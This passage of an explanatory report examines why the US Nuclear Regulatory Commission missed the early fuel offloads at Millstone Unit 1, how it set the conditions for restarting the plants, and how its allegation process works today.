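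Every three months the board also reviewed allegations that had been open for more than 180 days to find out why. This review normally left out cases the board had referred to the Office of Investigations. If the staff handled Galatis's 1994 allegation under these rules, it would have lost that protection against delay once the investigators took it over. The rules also excluded 2.206 petitions from the definition of an allegation, so his petition of August 1995 followed a separate procedure.

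A larger limitation was that the allegation process began only when somebody complained. The early offloads for which the NRC later cited the company all took place before Galatis raised his concern. Better handling of his allegation could have shortened the years of argument that followed, but only routine inspection and licence review could have prevented those offloads.

### Who looked into the failure

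The Inspector General's office looked most directly at what NRC staff had known. It issued its findings on 21 December 1995 as *NRC Failure to Adequately Regulate - Millstone Unit 1*. In 1996 it issued two more reports on the staff's handling of Millstone, one about the company's 1991 self-assessments and the other about refuelling.

NRC management commissioned a broader review of how the agency and the company had handled Millstone employees' concerns since 1985. Thompson described in *Followup to the Annual Report on Allegations and Responses to Recommendations* (1997) how the Millstone Independent Review Group studied selected cases in depth and interviewed more than 40 people, including NRC staff, company managers, and current and former employees. In August 1996 the group discussed its preliminary findings privately with allegers, then held public meetings with the company and local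 residents.

The group was less independent than its name suggests, because Taylor, the NRC's executive director, had assigned the evaluation to the reactor office, whose own work was part of what needed examining. The office had little to gain by exaggerating the group's criticisms of the NRC, which is a reason to take them seriously.

A separate task group looked for lessons in the refuelling problem. Its members came from the reactor office, the office that analysed operating data, and an NRC region that did not oversee Millstone. They worked mainly from the results of other inspections and investigations, and reported in September 1996. *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* (Thompson, 1997) summarised their findings for the commissioners and proposed policy changes.

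The NRC had also begun examining its treatment of allegers before Galatis contacted it. In July 1993 it appointed a team to reassess how it protected them from retaliation. According to the NRC, the team sought comments from NRC offices, other federal agencies, licensees, former allegers and the public. The team's report, NUREG-1499, came out in January 1994 with 47 recommendations. By November 1996 the staff had completed every recommendation that the Commission had approved and that was within the staff's control.

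The review group accepted that some of these reforms, if made sooner, might have prevented the failures at Millstone. All the cases it studied in detail had reached the NRC before the reforms took effect. That partly excuses the individual staff members, but it also means the agency had a long list of weaknesses in hand about four months before its investigators opened their case on the Unit 1 offloads.

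### Inspectors who did not know the safety analysis

The Inspector General found that the regional staff knew Unit 1 unloaded its whole core, but they told his investigators they did not know this was inconsistent with the normal refuelling case in the plant's safety report. Headquarters staff had opportunities to evaluate the practice but did not. Jackson gave this account to Senator Lieberman in her letter of 30 November 1995, which the NRC made public.

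Representative Sam Gejdenson of Connecticut discussed the final report in a letter to Jackson on 2 January 1996, which is also in the NRC's public files. He wrote that the resident inspectors were unfamiliar with the sections of the safety report that governed refuelling. They often assumed that Unit 1 had permission for full-core offloads because they had seen other plants do them. According to the passage he quoted, resident inspectors had received no plant-specific guidance or briefings.

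Their assumption was understandable because full-core offloads were common. An inspector watching the fuel move could not tell whether the engineers had analysed that offload as a normal or abnormal event, or how long they had assumed the fuel would cool before being moved. To find that out, he had to read the analysis and compare it with the plant's schedule.

Thompson's summary of the task group's findings shows that the problem went beyond Millstone. Some NRC staff did not clearly understand what a licensing basis was, staff and licensees both had trouble finding the relevant documents, and inspectors did not always use them. After Millstone, the NRC began requiring inspectors to read the applicable parts of the safety report when preparing for an inspection and to verify that the plant had put its commitments into practice, which suggests that inspectors had not been doing so consistently.

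The discrepancies that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found in its survey of other reactors support the same conclusion. Inspectors at those plants had presumably missed them too, or seen no need to act on them.

### Years of warnings about the documents

The NRC had known for some time that plants' safety documents were in poor order. In the late 1980s its design inspections found that some licensees did not adequately control or understand the information their plants' designs depended on. In 1990 the staff proposed requiring companies seeking to renew a licence to compile a list of the documents in their licensing basis. The industry objected that the NRC already had all the documents on file, and in 1991 the Commission settled for a less demanding requirement.

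The Commission then asked operating plants to volunteer for a test of whether compiling the licensing basis was useful, but no company did. The staff instead audited 14 plants and recommended against requiring the compilation, because they judged that companies could retrieve the documents well enough and that NRC oversight would keep them up to date. Yet the staff also reported in 1992 that most of the new design information and commitments companies had sent the agency since licensing were missing from their safety reports.

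A rule already required licensees to update their safety reports periodically. In *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, Commissioner Greta Dicus (1997) wrote that the NRC had failed to implement the rule as the Commission intended, "for reasons that remain unclear to me", and that implementing it that way could have avoided much of the work the agency now faced. Later that year, NRC staff were still proposing guidance on how to update the reports (NRC, 1997).

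This history helps explain why inspectors had stopped routinely relying on the safety report, but it doesn't fully explain Unit 1. The company's own review found errors and omissions in that plant's report, but the 250-hour wait before a full-core offload was part of the analysis behind the storage amendment that the NRC had reviewed and approved in 1989. Headquarters staff therefore had the figure, but the agency had no reliable way of getting it to the inspectors at the plant.

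### What the staff knew, exactly

TIME reported that, according to documents Galatis found, the NRC's on-site inspectors and reactor office officials had known about the full-core offloads since at least 1987. But they may not have known that the offloads were starting too early, which was the main violation the NRC eventually cited.

Neither Jackson nor Gejdenson said in their letters whether anyone at the NRC knew how soon after shutdown the fuel was moved. Inspectors at the plant could have found out. They would have known when the reactor stopped, and the operators' logs, which Galatis later searched, recorded when the fuel began to move. But an inspector had little reason to compare the two times unless he knew that the analysis required a 250-hour wait.

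The NRC relied in April 1994 on the company's event report, which had gaps that made the problem harder to detect. The company supplied a fuller account only on 27 December 1995, after the petition and the public meeting on the Inspector General's preliminary findings. Thompson wrote that the Inspector General's investigations at Millstone and at Maine Yankee, another New England plant, had raised concerns about the NRC's reliance on information from licensees. The missing information largely explains why the agency treated the matter lightly in 1994, but not why nobody had checked the practice over the preceding two decades.

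The inspectors had another chance to examine how Unit 1 unloaded its fuel at the first refuelling after the event report. The unit shut down on 14 January 1994, and the summary of the NRC's *Millstone Nuclear Power Station Combined Inspection 245/94-01; 336/94-01; 423/94-01* records that operators removed fuel from the core "appropriately", despite delays from faulty equipment on the refuelling bridge. The inspectors may well have been right about that outage, since the agency's later list of early offloads ends in 1991, but their assessment did not settle what had happened in earlier years.

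### Warnings that went to different offices

By mid-1995, information about the Unit 1 pool had reached several parts of the NRC.

| Date | Information | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| By 1987 | Unit 1 unloads its whole core | Site inspectors and reactor office officials |
| October 1993 | The company's event report | Inspectors, who followed it up from April 1994 |
| April 1994 | Outside engineers' concerns about pool cooling | Director of the reactor office |
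| May 1994 | Suspected wrongdoing over past offloads | Office of Investigations |
| July 1995 | Betancourt's testimony supporting Galatis | An inspector from the regional office |

The April 1994 warning came through the Connecticut Department of Environmental Protection (1994), which forwarded letters to Russell, the head of the reactor office. The letter writers alleged that design deficiencies in Unit 1's pool could have catastrophic consequences. The NRC (1994) replied on 26 May that it knew of the pool-cooling issues Lochbaum and Prevatte had raised and was still evaluating how much they mattered for safety. Investigators had opened their case on the offloads twenty days before that reply.

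Keeping this information in separate files probably made the problem harder to see, but the official findings do not establish that it caused the delay. The NRC might not have acted even if one person had seen all of it together. Lochbaum and Prevatte were concerned about a different accident, so their warning would not have revealed the early offloads. The reactor office may also have known about the investigation already, since its board had a part in referring cases to the investigators under the 1990 rules.

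The agency did have trouble learning from allegations taken together. It had received many from Millstone since the late 1980s, and its inspections and investigations had confirmed many of them. But in early 1997 Thompson was still proposing that the staff analyse trends at each plant twice a year, before senior managers met to discuss plant performance. His staff could count the allegations made to the NRC but often had no comparable figures for concerns that workers raised with their employers. Without those figures, they could not tell whether a large number of allegations meant that employees distrusted the company or simply that they knew how to contact the NRC.

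At Millstone, however, company managers had received reports of distrust between employees and supervisors since 1991, and the NRC knew of repeated discrimination against employees. The agency's main mistake was failing to treat the employees' problems as a warning about the plant.

### Allegations as a "necessary burden"

The review group found an attitude among NRC staff that allegations were a "necessary burden" and detracted from more important work. In its summary, which the NRC (1996) released that October, the group also criticised the agency for slow or insensitive responses, weak follow-up of discrimination, unclear enforcement and poor methods of judging whether workers felt free to speak. It thought the NRC might have the same problems handling allegations at other plants.

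The reviewers also found that the vast majority of the concerns from Millstone had little safety significance. Many involved potentially important lapses in procedures or quality control, and a few turned out to matter for safety. An official who sees mostly minor complaints will easily come to expect the next one to be minor. The reviewers did not show that this happened to Galatis, but Driskill's apparent lack of urgency, which Galatis complained about, is consistent with it.

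The group's recommendations show what it thought the staff had been doing wrong. It urged them to treat every claim of discrimination as potentially significant for safety, even when the worker's technical concern seemed minor. It also warned against dismissing one employee's experience because many colleagues had reported no trouble. Fear of retaliation can spread quickly through a plant, and when workers stay quiet, both the company and the regulator lose information.

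NRC staff accepted much of this but disputed some of the evidence. The group had objected that company lawyers sat in on investigators' interviews with employees, which gave the company an advantage in defending itself. The staff replied that the interviews were generally voluntary, and that an employee could choose the company's lawyer unless there was a clear conflict of interest. They also thought the group had based its criticism of soft enforcement on a single case. In that case, the staff suspected company officers of taking part in discrimination or knowing about it, but thought they lacked the evidence to remove them. They stated their suspicion in a cover letter instead, which they considered aggressive, though the victim disagreed.

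NRC staff still handled some allegations carelessly after the rules improved. Under the 1990 procedures, staff were supposed to protect an alleger's identity, yet Driskill discussed Galatis's charges with the company. In its audits for 1996, the NRC found that its handling of allegations had generally improved, but that staff had inadvertently released allegers' identities several times in the previous twelve months.

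### Confusion over responsibility, and a belief that the risk was small

The review group called the NRC's dealings with the Department of Labor "cumbersome". The Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (1997), which Connecticut's legislature had created the previous year, also thought that confusion over which agency should answer whistleblowers delayed investigations. It held the NRC partly responsible for letting the conditions at Millstone persist. This is good evidence of confusion, but it concerns complaints of retaliation. The Labor Department had no role in judging whether a fuel pool met its safety analysis, so uncertainty about its responsibilities does little to explain why the NRC overlooked the offloads.

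It is plausible that staff ignored the offloads because they thought the danger was small, but this is mostly inference. The agency favoured full-core offloads, and in November 1995 its staff judged the risk at Unit 1 to be low. The task group looked back over the reviews that followed and found few problems of safety significance, although inspections at Northeast Utilities' plants did uncover some. Thompson also warned the commissioners that checking every licensing commitment could take inspectors away from the safety of day-to-day operations.

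But the low-risk judgement of 1995 came after the petition, so it can't show what staff believed in 1987 or 1991. The Inspector General found that headquarters had not evaluated the company's refuelling practices when it had the chance. Staff may have assumed the practice was safe, but that finding makes it unlikely that they had worked out how safe it was and decided not to act.

### Was the regulator too close to the company?

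Galatis suspected that the NRC was deliberately helping the company. He told TIME that in 1995 NRC officials were giving it "quiet coaching" to clear the way for that autumn's offload. He had found a draft NRC inspection report on the fuel pool in the files of the company's licensing department. Someone at the agency had emailed it there. Norton, the acting Inspector General, asked TIME, "What was that doing in Northeast's files?"

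The draft is evidence of an improper or at least careless exchange. An official might have sent it to check the facts or to let the company soften the criticism before publication, and TIME did not establish which. Andersen's meeting with the company that June is also ambiguous. His refusal to see Galatis looks one-sided, yet he recommended the route that exposed the company to more scrutiny. Even if officials did help the company in 1995, that can't explain why inspectors had failed to question the offloads years earlier.

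Jackson addressed the wider suspicion of collusion in her November letter to Lieberman, more than three months before TIME's cover date. She wrote that the Inspector General had found no evidence that NRC staff "conspired with the licensee to cover up matters" related to refuelling, but she thought the agency should have focused on the practice sooner. She asked her staff to re-examine how companies changed their plants without prior approval, what inspectors and headquarters should each do to check those changes, and how to involve the public when a case caused substantial concern.

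Her answer leaves open the possibility that NRC officials could have come to share the company's outlook, or avoided confronting it, without conspiring to hide anything. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the government watchdog group POGO, made this broader charge against the agency. It cited a 1993 Inspector General report in which NRC inspectors said they were dissuaded from finding violations. It also said that NRC managers had accepted all 25,000 of the industry's opinions on new technical specifications, over their own staff's objections. POGO chose these examples to make a case, and they concern the NRC's relations with the industry in general. They make undue deference at Millstone more believable but don't show that it caused the failure there.

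The survey of other plants found similar problems at reactors with other owners, which is evidence against a special relationship with Northeast Utilities as the main cause. The NRC may still have trusted the whole industry too much. The evidence for ignorance is stronger, but it comes largely from what the staff told the Inspector General, and admitting that they had known and let the problems pass would have been more damaging to them.

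Connecticut's advisory council recommended that the NRC rotate its resident inspectors more often. That might keep inspectors from growing too friendly with the people they oversee. But it would also give them less time to learn each plant's documents, and the inspectors at Unit 1 had made mistakes partly because they assumed that what they had seen at other plants applied there too.

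## What did the NRC require before the reactors could restart?

Between June and October 1996, the NRC began requiring a vote of its commissioners before the Millstone reactors could restart. Until then, Northeast Utilities might have been able to end the shutdown by supplying information. The NRC also required two outside checks, one of the plants and one of how the company treated workers who raised safety concerns. Reviewers could check the plants against documents, but it was harder to tell whether workers had become willing to speak up. The NRC ended the second check in March 1999, although its own staff still saw "some fragility" in the company's programmes.

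### How restart became the NRC's decision

The NRC took control of restart on 28 June 1996 (*Nuclear Engineering International* gives a July date). Its executive director wrote to tell the company that the Commission had put all three reactors in Category 3 of its watch list and would vote on their restart (Taylor 1997, *Millstone Restart Review Process*). Category 3 was for plants with weaknesses serious enough to keep them shut until the owner had shown substantial improvement.

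Being on the watch list did not change a plant's licence. But in a letter of 13 August, the company agreed not to take any Millstone reactor critical (start its chain reaction) until the Commission approved. The next day the NRC issued a confirmatory order, which makes a licensee's commitments legally binding. The order's numbered requirements cover only the outside verification of the plants, but its text also confirms the commitments in the company's letter. Even if only the numbered requirements were binding, the company could not restart a reactor until the NRC was satisfied with the verification.

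The company consented to the order and waived its right to a hearing, but it had little choice. The NRC (1996) had already announced on 8 August that its staff would ask the company to commit to outside inspection and would then issue the order.

The NRC's second order, the *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (24 October 1996), did not depend on the company's consent, but the company had 20 days to answer or request a hearing.

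| | Check of the plants | Check of the treatment of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 14 August 1996, with the company's consent | 24 October 1996, without prior consent |
| Who chose the overseer | The company, subject to NRC approval | The company, subject to NRC approval |
| Who paid | The company | The company |
| Who received the findings | The NRC and the company, at the same time | The NRC and the company, at the same time, at least quarterly |
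| What the overseer examined | Whether selected systems matched the licensing basis | How the company handled concerns and the people who raised them |
| What ended it | The NRC's satisfaction, before each reactor restarted | The NRC's satisfaction that the company had corrected the causes |

In November 1996 the NRC put its Millstone work under a new Special Projects Office, led by William Travers. At other plants, a restart panel normally made its recommendation to the regional administrator. Travers chaired the Millstone panel and also held the regional administrator's powers over restart, so he passed his own panel's recommendation up towards the commissioners.

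### Checking the plants against their licensing basis

By mid-June 1996 the company had listed 881 deficiencies in the design of the plants and the control of changes to them, and it planned to correct 378 of these before restarting Unit 3. By 2 July it had listed 1,187 and planned to correct 597 before the restart. The NRC decided that the company's own programme was not enough, though the growing list could have been a sign that the company was at last looking properly. The company had known since 1991 that its internal checks were weak and had not fixed them. The NRC also acknowledged signs of weakness in its own oversight of Millstone, which strengthened the case for bringing in outsiders.

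The outside team could begin its review of a reactor only after the company had finished looking for problems there, so the review tested how thorough the company had been.

Taylor described the plan for Unit 3, where the company expected to review about 80 structures, systems and components important to safety. The contractor would examine four systems in depth, including their design, maintenance, testing and every modification since the reactor received its licence. For the others, it would check some critical design features, especially those needed to limit an accident. It would also check how the company had controlled a random sample of changes to the plant. NRC inspectors would examine two systems, one within the contractor's review and one outside it.

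The NRC wanted to draw conclusions about all the systems from the four that the contractor examined closely. It planned to choose those four partly for their risk, complexity and history of problems. A sample chosen this way is more likely to reveal faults than a random one, so a good result would be stronger evidence that the other systems were sound.

Members of the public objected that the company would select and pay the contractor, and that a firm dependent on the nuclear industry might be biased. In response, Taylor ruled out any firm with current involvement with the reactor under review, more than limited past involvement, or an ownership interest in the company. The contractor's individual reviewers could have no past involvement with that reactor and no shares or pension rights in the company. They would do most of the work away from Millstone, and NRC representatives would monitor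 their technical discussions with the company.

Some people also worried that the company would learn in advance which systems the contractor would examine. The NRC responded by letting Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council recommend one or two systems, but did not promise to accept the recommendations.

These precautions dealt well with ties to Northeast Utilities, but less well with dependence on the industry as a whole. Taylor conceded it was hard to find a competent firm that had never worked for the company. In December 1996, Northeast Utilities proposed the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy.

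NRC staff listed the verification among the key issues for the commissioners to consider before voting on Unit 3 (NRC, 1998). The order required the NRC to be satisfied with the verification before restart, so the commissioners' approval implies that the agency accepted the results.

### Overseeing the treatment of workers

The second order followed several reports with similar conclusions. In January 1996 the company's own reviewers found that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns, and that the company had not carried out earlier recommendations in a coordinated way. The NRC concluded that the company had not established a safety-conscious work environment, in which people can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. In a later enforcement letter, the NRC listed the failure to encourage workers to report safety problems as one reason the reactors were still shut.

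The company had to write a plan for handling concerns and protecting the people who raised them, then hire an outside overseer. It proposed Little Harbor Consultants in December 1996. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) records that the NRC approved the firm conditionally in April 1997 and formally in August, after both companies had certified that Little Harbor was financially independent. The contract barred Little Harbor from working at any Northeast Utilities plant for 12 months after the order ended, so that it would not write flattering reports in the hope of more business.

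Little Harbor had free access to the site and could investigate alleged harassment. The company had to respond to each of Little Harbor's recommendations. If a worker brought Little Harbor a safety concern, it had to encourage the worker to tell the company or, failing that, the NRC. If the worker would do neither, Little Harbor had to forward the concern to the NRC. It had to protect workers' identities but could not withhold them from the NRC.

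Little Harbor drew up a list of 12 attributes of an ideal safety culture and compared conditions at Millstone with it. It held structured interviews with employees in the summer of 1997 and again in February 1998, observed daily work and reviewed the company's programmes. The company had set four success criteria for restart, and Little Harbor used the 12 attributes to evaluate the company's performance on them. In April 1998 it found that performance acceptable on all four.

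The company expanded its employee concerns programme from three or four full-time staff to about 25. It also created a panel of employees to survey their colleagues, and an Executive Review Board to look for signs of retaliation before managers disciplined anyone.

The board was a response to problems that arose after the reforms had begun. In the summer of 1997, managers took action against two contractors working on motor-operated valves, then reversed it after the company judged it inappropriate. Disciplinary measures in the training department that July also led to allegations of discrimination. NRC staff reasonably took the company's response as evidence that managers had become willing to admit mistakes, but the incidents also showed that an overseer on site did not prevent mistreatment.

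### What showed that workers would speak?

The most direct evidence came from surveys and interviews. Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, reported that an "overwhelming majority" of employees were willing to raise concerns. Most who had used the company's concerns programme said they would use it again. Little Harbor's own work supported these results.

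However, a worker who fears retaliation may also be reluctant to admit it to an interviewer, and a good result for the whole site can hide a department where workers are afraid, much as the NRC's review group had warned in 1996.

Workers' behaviour was more informative. The concerns programme received about 14 cases a month in 1997, or roughly 168 in the year, whereas the NRC had previously received an average of 42 allegations a year from Millstone. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the programme took complaints about anything from nuclear safety to sexual harassment, but employees were clearly using it. Travers also reported that allegations to the NRC had fallen substantially in the later months of 1998. That fall alone could have meant either that workers trusted the company more or that they were more afraid to speak up, but it is more encouraging because they were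 still taking concerns to the company.

Other measures were weaker evidence of employees' willingness to raise concerns. In leadership surveys, employees rated their managers on a scale from 1 to 8, and the overall score rose from 4.71 in November 1996 to 5.80 a year later. But employees may think a manager is effective and still hesitate to bring him bad news. The company also counted "focus areas", parts of the organisation with a troubled work environment. The number fell from 33 in mid-1997 to nine in March 1998, but by then the company had stopped listing problems that it caught early. Callan accepted that policy but warned that the count might no longer be a useful indicator.

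Besides using the surveys, NRC staff reviewed 18 files from the concerns programme, attended training sessions and meetings, and sent a team to evaluate both the company and Little Harbor. In the files, they found that investigators had, with some minor lapses, protected identities and reached conclusions supported by the evidence. But they also relied "considerably" on Little Harbor's findings, which they judged accurate after comparing them with their own.

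The company's arrangements for improving the work environment had looked weak until late November 1997, so there was only a five-month record of improvement when the staff recommended restarting Unit 3. All three reactors were also idle during that time, so workers did not yet have to raise concerns that might force the company to stop a reactor that was earning money. The NRC partly addressed this by keeping Little Harbor in place after restart, which the staff expected to continue for at least six months.

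At the NRC's *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight of Millstone Station's Employee Concerns* (1999), held in January, Jackson acknowledged that some critics had accused the agency of trying to whitewash the harassment of employees. The Inspector General had recently reported on how NRC staff handled harassment complaints at Millstone, and Jackson had given Travers, by then the agency's executive director, until 22 January to propose corrections. She hoped that this and the agency's other actions would show its commitment to protecting workers. These actions did not settle how far the NRC could trust what employees told interviewers.

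The company's managers presented mixed evidence at the meeting. They showed survey results and performance figures, but Mike Morris, the chief executive, also described having breakfast with employees who, he said, felt comfortable raising any issue with him. His account is weak evidence, since employees who were afraid would have had reason to hide their fear from him.

### The vote to end the oversight

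On 12 January 1999, Travers recommended that the commissioners end the second order. Little Harbor had already said it would support that decision. Travers cited seven months of good performance with little involvement from the overseer, but he thought further inspections and outside audits would be useful because the company was reorganising its management.

The company offered to keep Little Harbor on for periodic audits, which meant dropping the 12-month ban on further work by the firm. Travers did not object, because the firm had been suitably critical and local people trusted it. That was reasonable in this case, but such a ban gives an overseer less reason to stay independent if the overseer expects the NRC to waive it.

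The commissioners ended the order on 9 March. According to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999), four approved and Jackson disapproved in part. She accepted that conditions had improved, but pointed out that the staff's recommendation relied partly on future audits that the company would no longer have to hold. She wanted a modified order or a licence amendment to keep the audits compulsory until the reorganisation was complete and the Commission had decided on Unit 2. Dicus thought the company should have the chance to show its commitment. Jeffrey Merrifield wanted the staff to reconfirm that the company intended to continue the audits until the fragility was gone.

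Jackson had the better argument, because the NRC could have kept the audits compulsory with little added burden. The agency did continue to watch the company. NRC staff told a Connecticut council meeting in February 2000 that they had recently finished their third inspection of the work environment since the previous July. They also said continued oversight by Little Harbor was a condition of lifting the order.

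In January the NRC had not finished its enforcement action over the 1997 valve case, and the staff expected to issue it only after the commissioners' decision. A separate team was reviewing three investigations of alleged discrimination. Its report, the NRC's *Millstone Units 1, 2, and 3* (1999), is dated 12 March, three days after the decision.

### Restarts, penalties and costs

On 15 June 1998, the commissioners authorised Unit 3 to restart, and it did so in July after about 27 months offline. They approved Unit 2's restart after a briefing on the remaining issues on 14 April 1999. According to the Nuclear Energy Advisory Council, the reactor began powering up on 14 May, nearly 39 months after it stopped. The company never restarted Unit 1, which it closed for economic reasons, according to Christianity Today.

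The NRC fined the company for discrimination and for the wider failings at Millstone, but not for the fuel pool violations. Christianity Today also reported a criminal investigation.

The repairs cost far more than the fines. Christianity Today, citing a later article in TIME, put the cost of the repairs at at least $1 billion. That figure is not comparable to Galatis's estimate of $5 million to $15 million for the Unit 1 pool, because the repairs covered three reactors and many defects unrelated to the pool.

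The company also had to replace the electricity the reactors were not producing. Christianity Today reported that replacement power cost $500,000 a day during a Unit 1 outage. At that rate, replacing one idle reactor's output would cost more than $180 million a year, and the NRC's 1997 fine of $2.1 million would equal the cost of about four days of replacement power.

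## How does the NRC take in and sort an allegation today?

The two Millstone orders applied to one company, but a safety concern that a worker at any American plant takes to the NRC goes through the agency's standard allegation process. An NRC employee writes the concern down and sends it to a coordinator, and a board of managers normally meets within 30 days to decide what to do. The NRC accepts any concern that fits its definition of an allegation, even if there is little evidence for it. Its policy is also to ask the company about the concern whenever possible and appropriate.

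Under these rules, Galatis would probably have heard from the NRC about three months sooner than he did in 1994, and the board would have had strong reasons not to send his main concern to Northeast Utilities. The NRC could still have approved the company's licence amendment before resolving his allegation.

### The rules in force

The current rules are in the NRC's Management Directive 8.8, *Management of Allegations*, which the agency approved on 25 January 2024. Its short directive assigns responsibilities, and its longer handbook sets out the steps. The rules bind all NRC employees except the Inspector General's staff, who have their own procedures.

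The NRC has since begun to reorganise. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) reported that the agency announced the change on 4 February 2026 and hoped to carry it out by the end of September. According to the NRC's *Enforcement* page, the Office of Enforcement develops the policy on allegations. The plan in the NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector* (2026) would split that office's allegations staff between the office for nuclear materials and a new office for reactor inspections. The inspection office would oversee the whole allegations programme and absorb the Office of Investigations as a division.

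The plan doesn't mention Directive 8.8 or announce new procedures, so the 2024 rules presumably still apply, though some of their office names may be out of date. The move could help allegations reach the inspectors who need them, but it would also put the allegation programme under the official whose inspectors may have missed the reported problem. The NRC acknowledged only that giving up a central office might reduce efficiency somewhat, and promised strong oversight to keep practice consistent.

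### Taking in a concern

Any NRC employee may receive an allegation in person, by telephone, by email or on paper. Employees must also recognise allegations in newspapers, broadcasts and social media posts, so an article like TIME's could start a case even if nobody had contacted the agency. The NRC normally trains new employees in the process within 30 days of their starting work, and repeats the training every two years in the offices most likely to need it.

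The alleger doesn't have to supply proof or name a rule the company has broken. For example, the NRC treats a complaint that workers are afraid to speak up as an allegation, even though no regulation requires a safety-conscious work environment and the agency can't cite a company for lacking one. Because the NRC accepts every concern, staff spend time on weak claims, but no single inspector can dismiss a concern on first hearing it.

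The definition of an allegation does leave some matters out:

- problems that company employees report to the NRC as part of their jobs, unless they suspect wrongdoing or are unhappy with how the company is handling the matter
- problems already in the company's corrective action programme, its system for recording and fixing faults, unless someone says the company is handling them badly
- 2.206 petitions and arguments filed in formal hearings
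- misconduct by NRC employees, which goes to the Inspector General
- claims of retaliation that someone makes on another person's behalf
- ordinary workplace safety, which is mainly a matter for the Labor Department

The exclusion for corrective action programmes could disadvantage a worker who doesn't know the rules. Many faults that worry plant staff are already in the company's system, so the NRC may not treat a report of the fault alone as an allegation. The report becomes an allegation if the worker adds, for example, that the company has ignored the fault for a year.

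NRC staff do not accept information "off the record." They tell anyone who offers it that the agency receives all information officially and acts on it. This prevents staff from learning of a hazard and then feeling bound to keep quiet, although some people may decide to say nothing on those terms.

The NRC accepts anonymous allegations. Staff still ask for a name and contact details, because without them they can't ask the alleger follow-up questions or report their findings. If a caller refuses, the employee writes down the number shown on the telephone, tells the caller, and asks whether the NRC may use it if safety requires. An alleger can also ask the NRC not to contact them again. Staff explain the drawbacks but respect the request unless they need more information to protect public health and safety.

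The NRC employee who receives the concern informs a supervisor and should send a written record to the Office Allegation Coordinator within five calendar days, without keeping a copy. The coordinator gives the allegation a number, opens a file, and enters each concern separately in a tracking database. In general, nobody may check whether the allegation is true or discuss it with the company until the Allegation Review Board has met. This rule stops an official from settling the matter in an informal call to the plant.

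### The first board meeting

The board normally holds its first meeting within 30 calendar days after the NRC receives the allegation. By the same deadline, staff normally send the alleger a letter acknowledging the allegation and restating the concerns. The board now has longer to meet than it did in Galatis's time. Under the reactor office's 1990 procedures, it had to meet within about three weeks, and the alleger had to hear back within about five.

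A senior manager from the office responsible for the case chairs the board. The coordinator and at least one other person from that office also sit on it. If the allegation involves possible wrongdoing or retaliation, an investigator and a lawyer should attend. If either misses the meeting, they review the decisions afterwards. The chair makes the final decisions, and the minutes must record the reasons.

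The board is therefore a management meeting, not an independent panel. Its members usually know the plant and can assign staff to the problem. They also belong to the office that oversees the plant, so they may have to judge a concern about something their colleagues overlooked.

For each concern, the board considers how much it matters for safety, chooses the follow-up, names the people responsible and estimates when they should finish. The handbook sets no deadline for completing the evaluation. The board can combine several kinds of follow-up:

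| Follow-up | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| Inspection | NRC inspectors |
| Technical review | NRC technical staff |
| Technical assistance request | Specialists in another NRC office, who must agree to take it on |
| Request for information | The licensee, whose answer NRC staff then check |
| Referral | Another agency, such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency for emergency plans outside the plant |
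| Investigation | The Office of Investigations, or another agency such as the Labor Department |

The board can also transfer the whole allegation to another NRC office. If a concern might affect other plants, the coordinator must notify the headquarters and regional offices responsible for those plants.

The NRC acts faster on an overriding safety issue, which it defines as an actual or potential threat to public health, safety or security that is immediate, significant or both, and that calls for timely action by the licensee. The coordinator and the receiving employee's supervisor look for such a threat as soon as the allegation arrives. If they see one, managers can act at once and hold the board meeting afterwards to confirm what they did. Staff normally telephone the company, ask it to examine the problem, and follow up in writing. They try to tell the alleger but don't wait for a reply.

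### When the NRC asks the company

A request for information is a letter asking the licensee to examine an allegation about itself and report back. The NRC says it uses these letters mainly because the licensee is primarily responsible for running the plant safely and has ready access to the people, equipment and documents involved, so it can fix a problem quickly. The licensee's answer also shows the agency how the company treats employees' concerns.

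Before sending a request, staff must make all reasonable efforts to tell the alleger, and the board considers any objection. The alleger has no general right to stop it. But unless the allegation raises an overriding safety issue, staff generally do not ask the company if any of these conditions applies:

- The letter couldn't give enough detail without revealing who the alleger is. The alleger can waive this condition by accepting the risk.
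- The company could use what it learned to compromise an investigation or inspection.
- The allegation concerns senior managers, or the people who would normally receive the request, so an independent evaluation is unlikely.
- The information came from a federal or state agency that does not want the company to have it.

The board also considers the plant's history of allegations, how well the company has answered earlier requests, and whether an inspection would be better. These are matters of judgement, and the word "generally" gives the board some discretion even when a condition applies.

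The letter isn't public and must not identify the alleger. In its reply, the company has to describe the qualifications and independence of the people who did the review. If they interviewed workers or checked a sample of equipment, the NRC expects the company to justify the number of interviews, the questions and the size of the sample. It also expects the company to report any possible violation it finds.

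NRC staff then review the answer and should verify some of it by other means. They can confirm that the procedures and calculations the company cites exist and are relevant, look at recent inspection results, ask further questions, or do their own inspection or technical review. These checks vary greatly in strength. Looking up a cited calculation takes little effort but won't reveal one the company left out. If the company's review was not thorough, staff can ask for more work or examine the concern themselves.

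### Keeping track of the case and closing it

The NRC should normally send the alleger a status letter at least every 180 days while a concern remains open. The board should meet again six months after the NRC received the allegation and about every four months after that. It can skip these scheduled reviews if no technical question is open and the case is waiting only for investigators or the Labor Department, or if another government agency still has to finish work on the technical concern. The board should also meet again if new information changes the safety significance.

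To close a concern, staff must decide whether it is valid and explain how they examined it, and the branch chief must agree with their reasons. The board and the coordinator can also close a concern if they find that there was too little information to reach a conclusion. The NRC closes the allegation only after it has closed every concern within it and written to the alleger, if it knows who that is. If staff relied on the company's answer, the letter must separate what the company found from what the NRC checked itself.

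The NRC can find that events took place as a worker described and still send a letter saying it did not substantiate the concern, because staff found no safety problem or breach of requirements. The letter should acknowledge the facts that the worker got right. If the worker objects to the outcome, the board must meet again, and the NRC normally replies within 30 days.

Under the rules, the NRC shares less about security concerns. If a concern might reveal a weakness common to many plants, the letter restates it but gives no details of the NRC's evaluation or conclusion.

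### Protecting the alleger's identity

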